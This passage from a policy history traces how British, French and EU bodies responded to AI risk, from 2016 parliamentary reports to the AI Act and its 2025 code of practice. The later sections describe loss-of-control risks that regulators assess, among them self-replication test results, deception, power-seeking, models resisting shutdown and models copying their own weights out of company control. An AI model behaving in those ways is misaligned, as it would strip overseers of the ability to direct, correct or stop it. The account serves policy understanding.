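| Lords: no general AI law yet | Agreed | Accepted and carried out |
| Lords: yearly progress report to Parliament | Left open | No regular series known |
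| Lords: global summit by the end of 2019 | No commitment | Later matched in 2023 |
| Lords: cross-sector AI code | Postponed | Later matched in part, by principles for regulators in 2023 |

### General AI enters government policy

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation started work in late 2018. Its first two large reviews covered online targeting and bias in automated decisions, which were useful subjects but brought it no closer to general AI. It never wrote the cross-sector code. In 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The centre had concentrated on short-term problems, as Price had warned a body without an explicit long-term remit would.

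The British government changed its position on general AI in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021. It said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring. It conceded that general AI might sound like science fiction but said worry about it was not limited to the fringes of the field. It also planned to work with security officials, the military and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

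Neither committee had asked for this passage. The strategy as a whole fulfils the Lords' request for a national framework, but it goes further than they had on general AI. The government did little at first to carry out its plan to prevent catastrophes. The plan had no budget of its own, and ministers spent much of the next eighteen months on regulation, keeping to the approach they had agreed with the Lords in 2018. A policy paper of March 2023 gave existing regulators five principles to apply, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. Like the Lords' code, these principles are the same for every sector, but they don't forbid giving AI the power to harm or deceive.

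Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, told the Commons committee in 2016 that researchers were not as far along as they should be in verifying algorithms. In January 2023 he returned with his colleague Michael Cohen, who told MPs that an AI more capable than people might kill everyone. In an interim report that August, the committee listed existential risk among twelve challenges for AI governance, whereas its predecessor had given the subject one paragraph and taken no position.

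By then the government had announced, after the release of GPT-4, £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. In November 2023 it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, to keep the country from being surprised by rapid advances in AI. The institute's staff test new models before and after release, study whether developers' safeguards work, and research ways of keeping systems under human control.

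The institute is much closer to Price's proposal than to the commission the MPs recommended. It monitors the frontier of AI permanently and has an explicit interest in dangers that have not yet arrived. It also has a large technical staff who can run experiments, which Price didn't ask for. It lacks the broad membership of lawyers, philosophers and members of the public that the MPs recommended, and nobody asked it to advise on "limits to its progression". No document shows that officials built it because of either proposal, so it counts as "later matched".

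The institute opened at a summit at Bletchley Park that loosely matched the Lords' request. The summit took place four years late and outside London, and ministers organised it around the dangers of the most advanced models rather than a general ethical framework. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories' concerns included loss of control, whereas five years earlier the Lords had thought the real risks of AI were far more mundane.

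In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still kept teams working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research. In December 2025 it reported that the best models' success rate in simplified tests of self-replication had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent. In these tests, a model tries to obtain computers and copy itself to them. A model that passes might still fail against real security measures.

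The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on agreements with companies, which can in principle withdraw or limit what they share. Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, it committed to legislate. The Commons committee pressed for this legislation. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers agreed in January 2025 that AI needed its own legislation and said they would consult on proposals "shortly".

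Ministers have accepted the need for such a law, but as of early December 2026 there is no public sign that Parliament has passed one. Lord Holmes of Richmond, who sat on the Lords committee that advised against a general AI law in 2018, introduced a private member's bill in 2023 to create an AI authority. The Lords passed it, but it lapsed at the 2024 election, and he introduced it again in March 2025. His change of mind fits the committee's advice, which was only that a general AI law would be inappropriate "at this stage".

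Weapons policy changed less. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said it opposed weapons that operate without meaningful, context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life. This improves on the 2017 promise because it can apply to existing weapons. However, a ministry can involve people in designing, testing and launching a weapon and still let it select whom to kill. In December 2023 a new Lords committee on AI in weapons asked again for a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government again declined to adopt one.

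### France: control, usefulness and "demystification"

In March 2017, the French parliamentary office for science and technology (OPECST) published *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence"). Its rapporteurs were Claude de Ganay, a conservative member of the National Assembly, and Dominique Gillot, a Socialist senator.

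De Ganay and Gillot discussed general AI and superintelligence at greater length than either British committee. They considered the "singularity", a common name for the outcome of an intelligence explosion, and treated a machine takeover as a contested and improbable catastrophe scenario. Like the Lords a year later, they thought alarming stories about robots made it harder for the public to discuss the technology sensibly.

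De Ganay and Gillot made fifteen proposals. The first was to avoid overly strict legal constraints on research and to set any necessary rules at European or international level. They also called for safe, transparent and fair algorithms, a charter for AI and robotics, and a national institute on the ethics of both to lead public debate. They urged vigilance about sensational and alarmist uses of the idea of AI. So "controlled" in their report's title meant mainly that society should decide how people use AI. They did not propose research on controlling a machine more capable than its makers.

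Guarding against false alarm is reasonable, but officials who follow that advice will tend to discount correct warnings too, unless somebody has the job of checking them. The White House had proposed a list of milestones for this purpose in 2016, and OPECST proposed nothing comparable.

Two months after the office reported, Emmanuel Macron won the presidency, and his government started over on AI strategy. In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a prize-winning mathematician and a member of parliament for Macron's party, to prepare a national strategy. Villani published *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (in English, "For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence") on 28 March 2018.

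Villani's team gave superintelligence almost no attention. They were worried that France would depend on American and Chinese companies, and they wanted to concentrate public effort on health, transport, the environment and defence. Three of their proposals nevertheless bear on control:

- People with the right technical skills should be able to audit algorithms, by testing them where reading the code is not enough. The team also wanted more research on explaining how systems reach their results.
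- A national ethics committee for digital technology and AI should lead a public debate, on the model of the one France had for medicine and biology.
- An observatory should monitor the spread of autonomous weapons, much as existing bodies monitor nuclear, chemical and biological ones.

Macron adopted much of Villani's strategy the next day and promised €1.5 billion by 2022. The government took up the research proposals most fully. By 2019 it had chosen four interdisciplinary AI institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, creating the kind of network Villani had asked for.

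The ethics committee took longer to establish. At the prime minister's request, France's existing bioethics committee set up a pilot committee on digital ethics in December 2019, and the government made it permanent in 2024. The committee substantially carries out Villani's proposal, and it later matched OPECST's idea of a national institute. In 2020 the government also created PEReN, a small centre of data scientists, to help regulators examine digital platforms and their algorithms. PEReN partly matches the proposal on audits, but it mostly supports regulators and has no general power to inspect AI systems.

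There is no sign that the weapons observatory was set up. The Ministry of the Armed Forces instead created its own ethics committee. In 2021 the committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of operation and act outside the chain of command, but to allow weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders kept control of them. This is more informative than the British promise of 2017, because the committee also set conditions for the weapons it permitted. But the weapons it ruled out were again ones that no army would want, because they could disregard orders.

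France had no body for testing the most advanced models until January 2025, when the government announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, shortly before hosting an international AI summit in Paris. INESIA has no legal status of its own and coordinates four existing organisations, including PEReN and the state cybersecurity agency. Its tasks include analysing systemic risks to national security and testing models' reliability. Neither OPECST nor Villani had proposed such a body. When INESIA was announced, Britain had been testing advanced models for more than a year.

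## Why did the European Parliament call for robot rules in 2017, and which did it get?

Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, led the legal affairs committee's work on robots. In May 2016, five months before the White House and the House of Commons committee reported, she drafted a resolution warning that AI might one day threaten human survival. Parliament passed the resolution on 16 February 2017 without the warning but with stronger language on human control and long-term research.

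Delvaux's main concern in the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) was that EU product liability law did not suit machines that keep learning after they are sold. A victim had to prove the damage, a defect and the link between them. If a care robot learns to do something dangerous in its owner's home and causes an accident, the victim may get no compensation, because the manufacturer can reply that the robot was sound when it left the factory and the owner can reply that nobody could have foreseen the accident.

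Members of Parliament also worried that if the EU did nothing, European companies might have to follow standards that other countries had set. The United States, Japan, China and South Korea were considering rules of their own.

### What Parliament cut and what it added

The resolution is in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The passages that bear on advanced AI and on liability changed as follows:

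| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could surpass human intellect | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| What might follow if people did not prepare | A challenge to "humanity's capacity to control its own creation", and perhaps to the survival of the species | Nothing |
| Human control | No general requirement | Essential that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times" |
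| Research on risks | Programmes with a "short-term verification" of results | Research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" |
| Robots more autonomous than anyone could yet predict | Update the law once they become possible | Nothing |
| EU agency | Create one | Consider designating one |
| Who pays for damage | Strict liability (payment without proof of fault) as the rule | Strict liability or a "risk management approach", after a study |
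| Electronic persons | "specific rights and obligations" | Responsibility for damage, "in the long run" |

The published amendments show who objected to the warning. Three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, wanted to delete the whole sentence. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the "few decades" but cut everything about control and survival. Delvaux replaced "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective" and kept the warning. Two other members, Angel Dzhambazki and Notis Marias, also wanted to keep it, with small changes.

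The final sentence keeps Delvaux's timescale and makes Voss's cut. No member had proposed that wording, so it was probably a compromise between the political groups. The committee had agreed to it by January, when it sent the full chamber the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Delvaux doesn't seem to have changed her mind, since TheJournal.ie quoted her that month as saying that without rules humanity could face an "apocalyptic scenario" in which robots turned on their masters.

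The cut had no legal effect because the sentence was in the preamble. The new demands for control and long-term research were in the main text, where they counted for more. But without the warning, readers could easily think "control at all times" was about surgical robots and self-driving cars, and the Commission could answer it with ordinary product-safety rules.

The full Parliament disagreed mainly over employment. After the vote, Delvaux complained that a right-wing coalition had refused to consider job losses, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The resolution still passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

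### An agency, a register and an off switch

Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robots, covering developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years. It also asked for, or wanted the Commission to consider:

- an agency for robotics and AI, with its own budget and technical staff, to advise governments and monitor the use of robots;
- an EU-wide register of advanced robots, for the categories that needed one;
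- compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund for victims whom no policy covered;
- a charter with a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" for designers and users.

The licences were lists of duties and expectations, not permits that an authority could refuse or withdraw. One of the designers' duties was to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with "reasonable design objectives". For physical robots, this was weaker than existing law, because EU machinery rules already required most machines to have an emergency stop.

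The code of conduct was more original. It called reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability" and described a robot with a model of which actions it can undo, and how, so that its user could reverse a mistake. This works well if the robot has put a box on the wrong shelf, but not if it has given a patient the wrong drug. A designer could still use such a model to make the robot ask a person before doing anything irreversible.

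Parliament also wanted people to be able to obtain the reasons for any AI-assisted decision that substantially affected them. The House of Lords committee asked for much the same a year later. But Parliament went further and declared that it must always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form people can understand, which nobody could do for a large neural network in 2017.

Delvaux had warned about AI in general, but most of the measures she proposed were for robots. Parliament's proposed definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so the register would probably have left out a system that existed only as software, however capable.

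### How an electronic person would have paid

An electronic person would have been a robot that could owe money itself. The resolution mentions this status only as the last of six options for the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider", but the idea attracted most of the attention.

Delvaux's draft contains the fullest version of the scheme. The manufacturer, programmer, owner and user would pay into a fund for the robot, either once or periodically, and victims would claim against it. Anyone dealing with the robot could use its registration number to look up the fund, its limits and its contributors. The contributors' liability for property damage would be limited to the amount in the fund, but their liability for injuries would not. The draft also allowed the fund to receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's work, so that these payments could help cover its accidents,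 but Parliament dropped this provision.

Suppose a delivery robot with a fund of €50,000 does €80,000 of damage to a shop. The shopkeeper gets €50,000 and bears the other €30,000, even if the manufacturer could easily have paid.

Before Parliament voted, the lawyer Nathalie Nevejans advised it against giving robots legal personality. Her study for the legal affairs committee, *European civil law rules in robotics*, urged members to resist calls for legal personality that were based on science fiction. In April 2018 she helped organise an open letter to the Commission. Hansens counted 162 signatories in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human*, and RENFORCE Blog (2018), run by legal scholars at Utrecht, counted 257 by June.

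The signatories called the proposed status "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). They rejected its premise that nobody could prove who was responsible for a robot's actions, and thought that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They argued that a legal status modelled on natural persons might give robots rights that conflicted with human rights. If the model were a company instead, robots would need people to represent and direct them, according to the letter as quoted in UP' Magazine. The signatories feared that manufacturers would escape responsibility under either model.

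Delvaux replied that the experts had read only part of the resolution. She said Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had asked only for a study. She preferred to place responsibility on whoever could best prevent the harm. The adopted text supports her on both points, since it does not give robots rights and says that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". But the critics had some basis for raising robot rights, because Delvaux's draft had proposed "specific rights" for electronic persons and asked whether the law should regard robots as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects.

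Delvaux's draft also proposed that the more a robot could learn or act by itself, the less responsibility other parties, including manufacturers, should bear. Parliament reversed this, making whoever had trained the robot more responsible as its autonomy increased. This change matters more for advanced AI than the argument about personhood, because under the draft rule a developer could have reduced its liability by building a system that was harder to control.

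A roboticist who liked the report wrote in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) that the code of conduct was its most important proposal, and that it was a great shame journalists had concentrated on personhood instead.

The case against making robots electronic persons seems stronger, mainly because the status would add so little. Insurance and a fund can compensate victims without it. If contributors' payments don't depend on how safe the robot is, the status would also weaken their reason to make it safer. Insurers could correct this by charging more for dangerous robots, but they could do that under compulsory insurance alone.

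### "Human-in-command"

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, workers and other groups in the EU's lawmaking, adopted an opinion on AI on 31 May 2017, by 159 votes to 3 with 14 abstentions. The EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish edition of the opinion, rejects any form of legal personality for robots or AI. The committee argued that liability law prevents harm because producers know they may have to pay, and that this effect could disappear if liability passed to the robot. It also rejected the comparison with limited companies, arguing that a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. That claim is too strong, since shareholders often don't have to pay a bankrupt company's debts, but people do run companies, and the law can punish them for some kinds of misconduct.

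The committee's main principle was "human-in-command", under which machines remain machines and people keep control over them at all times. Catelijne Muller, the Dutch trade union representative who drafted the opinion, explained in the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence* that this meant both technical control and people deciding whether, when and how to use AI. The principle requires more than a working off switch on every machine, because a society can still lose command by handing over one task after another.

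The principle sets a goal but includes no method for reaching it. The committee did want AI systems to meet specific safety requirements before use, including requirements for behaviour in unfamiliar or critical situations, and it called for standard procedures to verify and validate the systems. It did not discuss whether a system might resist control.

The EESC listed superintelligence as one of eleven areas of concern, but gave it only two paragraphs. It reported that some experts wanted a kill switch or reset button for a superintelligent or runaway system, without saying whether it agreed. It presented Stephen Hawking as predicting that general AI would end the human race, when he had said that it could. The committee thought the debate about superintelligence was important but was drawing attention away from the effects of existing AI.

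However, unlike the Lords a year later, the EESC wanted officials, companies, unions, researchers and others to watch jointly for "game-changers" so that governments could respond in time. These included striking leaps in ability that might mean general AI was close. The proposal resembles the White House's request for milestone reports, but it involved a much wider range of groups, and the EESC offered to coordinate the debate itself. No regular series of such assessments is publicly known.

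### What the Commission did with the requests

Before the vote, the Luxembourg magazine Delano reported that the Commission did not seem eager to create an agency or draft a law on robot liability. The research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, called the report crucial, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, but emphasised investment and an existing robotics partnership with industry. Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, lists a formal reply that the Commission sent to Parliament in 2017, but the Commission did not then propose the directive that Parliament had requested.

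The Commission first examined whether existing law was good enough. It was already consulting the public on the product liability rules, and COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops, used the consultation to object to giving robots legal status as "electronic persons". The Commission then appointed a group of liability experts. In November 2019 they reported that robots did not need legal personality, according to Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability*. They thought the law could and should attribute the harm to existing people or organisations. They supported strict liability for those who operate particularly risky machines in public, and compulsory insurance in some cases.

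| Parliament's request | Grade by late 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Directive on civil law rules for robots | Partly carried out | New product liability rules in 2024; the Commission withdrew a second proposal |
| Compulsory insurance and a fund | Not carried out | No general EU scheme for robots |
| Study of electronic persons | Carried out | The Commission's experts advised against them |
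| Agency for robotics and AI | Later matched in part | The AI Office, inside the Commission |
| Register of advanced robots | Later matched in part | The AI Act's database of high-risk systems |
| Code of conduct and licences | Later matched in part | Voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019, but no licences |
| Human control and off switches | Later matched in part | The AI Act and new machinery rules |
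| Research into long-term risks | Unclear | Funding for trustworthy AI, but no dedicated programme known |

The Machinery Regulation of 2023, the least known of these measures, is due to apply from January 2027 and covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Manufacturers must keep such a machine within its defined task and space and make it possible to correct it at all times. For a factory robot, that is close to what Parliament wanted. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, a law review article, compares the regulation with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and notes that the regulation addresses people, while Asimov's laws are built into the machine. Parliament had also taken the view in 2017 that such rules should address people, since nobody could convert Asimov's laws into code.

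The EESC could claim a quicker success. In 2018, according to EU Reporter, Muller said the Commission's new expert group on AI, which she later joined, fully took up the committee's requests, including one for a European ethical code. She was judging the response to her own EESC opinion, but the Commission did ask the group to write ethics guidelines.

### Liability after 2017

Parliament returned to liability in October 2020, this time with Voss in charge. It stated that AI systems have no legal personality and dropped the idea of electronic persons. It proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Members cited the 2017 resolution, and the Commission cited the 2020 one when it proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Because of these citations, the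 2017 request for a directive counts as partly carried out, rather than only as similar to a later proposal.

The Commission's proposal was much weaker than Parliament's. Victims would still have to show that somebody was at fault, but they would not always have to prove exactly how the fault led to the AI's output. Courts would presume that link, unless the company disproved it, if the victim showed that the company had broken a relevant duty, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. Courts could also order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission left decisions on strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review. The EESC's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* supported the proposal but called for clearer legal definitions.

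In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year. Voss, who was steering the proposal through Parliament, objected. No replacement is publicly known as of early December 2026. People who suffer discrimination or purely financial loss because of an AI system must therefore rely mainly on national liability law and on other rules, such as equal treatment and data protection law.

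The revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed on the same day in 2022, became law in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It largely solves the problem of the care robot. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, except free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the cause was software or an update under its control. If the technology is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage, the court can presume either one if the victim shows that it is likely.

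However, manufacturers keep one defence that could matter a great deal for advanced AI. Unless a member state has removed it, a company is not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This exception is narrow for familiar products, but an AI developer might invoke it after a failure that no existing test could have found. The less researchers understand about how such systems work, the more plausible the defence becomes.

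## How did EU experts divide over long-term concerns, and what reached the AI Act?

In June 2018, while still working out how to answer the European Parliament on liability, the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Its 52 members came from academia, business and civil society, according to *High-level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence’s Ethics Guidelines available*, a notice from the car-parts makers' association CLEPA. The Commission asked the group for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. Much of the group's advice on existing AI became law in the AI Act of 2024. Its passage on general AI shrank to a paragraph before the guidelines were published, and the EU's rules on losing control of advanced models came later, from other sources.

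In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group. The group also included four ethicists and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. At least two members took long-term risk seriously: Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER says two of its researchers also advised the group.

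### A disagreement that ended in a footnote

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. At the start of a subsection headed "Potential longer-term concerns", the members wrote that the subject had been "highly controversial" among them and that they "did not reach agreement" on how much of a concern it was. They asked the public for help.

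They gave three examples, all of which they thought belonged to the very distant future. An AI might become conscious, and so able to suffer. An AI might make its own moral judgements and act on them, which would make it harder to hold people responsible. And a general AI might improve itself without supervision. According to a footnote, such a system might "lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived each round of redesign. American officials had requested research on the same problem in 2016.

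The experts argued that these outcomes might be very unlikely but could do very great harm. They therefore wanted to spend money on reducing the uncertainty, including about "black swans", events so rare that nobody can calculate their probability. The argument is weak when the probability is unknown, because officials can't work out how much to spend from the size of the harm alone, and any frightening enough scenario would qualify. But the experts were asking only for money to find out more, which is easier to justify than an expensive defence against something that may never happen.

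The public sent more than 500 comments on the draft as a whole, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group presented the final version on 8 April 2019, with a much shorter passage on the long term:

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In the first chapter, on ethical purpose | Among examples near the end |
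| Dangers | Three, each explained in a footnote | Five names in one footnote, including general AI and superintelligence, with no explanation |
| Disagreement | "Highly controversial"; no agreement | Some members see these as examples of long-term concerns; many others think them unrealistic |
| Request | Invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep the concerns in view and assess them regularly |

A short paragraph of the section survived along with the footnote, although Klöver and Fanta reported that only the footnote remained. The paragraph's call for regular assessments is slightly more specific than anything in the draft. The final text notes that experts disagreed about superintelligence, but it no longer includes an explanation of what might go wrong or why a machine might lose the values its designers gave it.

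### Who wanted what removed

The group assigned Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that pretend to be human. Metzinger later recalled in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the list had also covered AI that people could no longer understand and control.

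Industry representatives pressed the group to drop the term, according to the members Klöver and Fanta interviewed. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, as the leading opponent. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The public draft already used "critical concerns" instead, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

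Metzinger published his criticism when the guidelines came out. In extracts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said they ignored long-term risks, but he also called them the best in the world on the subject. More broadly, he accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they prolong ethical debates to delay binding law. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with him on passages the group did not use. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his complaint that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

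Industry pressure explains the loss of the red lines better than it explains the loss of the long-term passage. Two members who specialise in AI ethics, the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, reportedly threatened to resign over that passage. Floridi had argued in the magazine *Aeon* in 2016 that a truly intelligent machine was logically possible but "utterly implausible", since nobody knew how to begin building one, and that worrying about it distracted people from real evils.

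Metzinger also thought the scenarios very unlikely, but the two sides disagreed about whether they belonged in the document. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, because the guidelines were meant for people building and using AI in 2019, and a company with a credit-scoring program could do nothing about self-improving general AI. But the Commission had also asked the same experts how regulators should tackle AI's "mid- to long-term challenges", as the law firm Freshfields noted at the time.

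The draft listed general AI next to artificial consciousness, which probably made it easy for sceptics to reject all the long-term concerns together. A machine can be hard to control without being conscious or having a morality of its own, as the shutdown problem shows.

### Seven requirements and a stop button

The guidelines are voluntary. Their core is seven requirements for "trustworthy" AI, cut down from ten in the draft:

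1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

The group described three forms of human oversight. With a human *in the loop*, people can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human *on the loop*, they can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor how it runs. With a human *in command*, they oversee the system's effects on society and decide whether to use it and when to overrule it. Before joining the group, Catelijne Muller had put a version of this last principle at the centre of her 2017 opinion for the European Economic and Social Committee.

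The experts accepted that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, so they added that a system needs more testing and stricter governance the less oversight people can exercise over it. In the draft, they had also wanted systems to keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". This is the scalable oversight problem from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and it becomes harder as systems take on longer tasks that people rarely check.

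The guidelines end with a checklist of questions for developers. One is whether they have provided a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely. Another is whether this stops the whole process, stops part of it, or hands control to a person.

The group's second document, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, followed in June 2019. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting it, and Pachl had expected trouble, but on several points it was firmer than the guidelines. The experts advised the Commission to:

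- regulate by level of risk, with stronger rules where harm is more likely or more serious, and a precautionary approach where the risk is "unacceptable";
- ban the mass scoring of individuals;
- consider compulsory assessments and advance oversight for private systems that could significantly affect people's lives;
- set up ways to monitor AI's effects on society continuously.

They also urged policymakers not to give AI systems or robots legal personality, the idea that Parliament had floated in 2017.

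### From guidelines to law

Some members soon thought the Commission was wasting their work. The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020. Two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

The Commission's April 2021 bill was closer to what the experts wanted, because it sorted AI uses by risk as they had advised. The Commission said it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The final AI Act also cites the guidelines and lists their seven principles in its preamble. These acknowledgements are much firmer evidence of influence than a resemblance, so the advice to regulate by risk counts as carried out. Of the seven principles, the main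 one that lawmakers left to voluntary codes was societal and environmental well-being.

Human oversight became Article 14, which covers high-risk systems such as those that sort job applications or control critical infrastructure. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remember that people tend to trust a machine too much;
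- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. This goes further than the Pentagon's 2020 off-switch principle, because an off switch is of little use to an operator who can't tell that something is wrong. But lawmakers still assumed that the system wouldn't interfere with its off switch. Whether Article 14 applies also depends on what a system is for, so a developer doesn't have to comply merely because a model is very capable.

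All five of the group's "critical concerns" stayed in the final guidelines in some form, and they fared very differently in the Act:

| Concern in the guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Mass scoring of citizens | Banned |
| Identification without consent | Ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions, and on building face databases by untargeted scraping |
| AI posing as a person | Allowed, but people must know that they are dealing with AI |
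| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |
| Longer-term concerns | Nothing in the 2021 bill; duties for the most capable models added later |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices, among them harmful manipulation and emotion recognition at work and in schools. In 2019 Metzinger wrote that, realistically, only the new Commission taking office that year could develop convincing red lines. That Commission did so for scoring and, in part, for facial recognition. The strong version of his charge, that the ethics debate would replace law, therefore proved wrong, though he had reason to fear delay. His red line on uncontrollable AI did not become a prohibition.

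### The rules that came after ChatGPT

The 2021 bill regulated AI according to its intended use, which suits a system for screening job applicants but not a model that can write essays, program and answer medical questions. Member states began discussing "general purpose" AI in late 2021. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they adopted a negotiating position that covered it. Parliament added stricter rules in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of such models, but negotiators agreed on binding duties the following month. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, confirms that the chapter on general-purpose models came from the Council, which represents the member states, and from Parliament.

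The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose abilities could cause serious harm that spreads widely across the EU. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of President Biden's reporting threshold and about half of GPT-4's estimated total. A developer can try to show that a model above the EU threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it thinks the model poses such a risk.

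Developers of these models must:

- test them, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the models against theft and attack.

The dangers listed in the Act's preamble include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The expert group's draft had raised much the same concern five years earlier, but lawmakers credited the list to "international approaches", and some of it repeats a code that the G7 countries published in October 2023. The Act therefore later matched the group's work on this subject rather than adopting it.

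### What the code of practice says about loss of control

The Act leaves the details of these duties to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2015 open letter, chaired one of the working groups on safety. Marietje Schaake, who chaired another, had proposed in Parliament in 2016 to delete the warning that people might lose control of AI.

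The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking, and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The code therefore covers the possibility that a model might resist being switched off, which Article 14 does not.

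A signatory must decide in advance which levels of risk it will accept, usually by describing what a model could do at each level. It then tests the model, reports the results to the Commission's AI Office, and may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's control, the signatory has five days to report it.

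Signatories must also estimate when they will build a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of their existing ones. This is similar to the forecasts the White House asked industry for in 2016.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires developers to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

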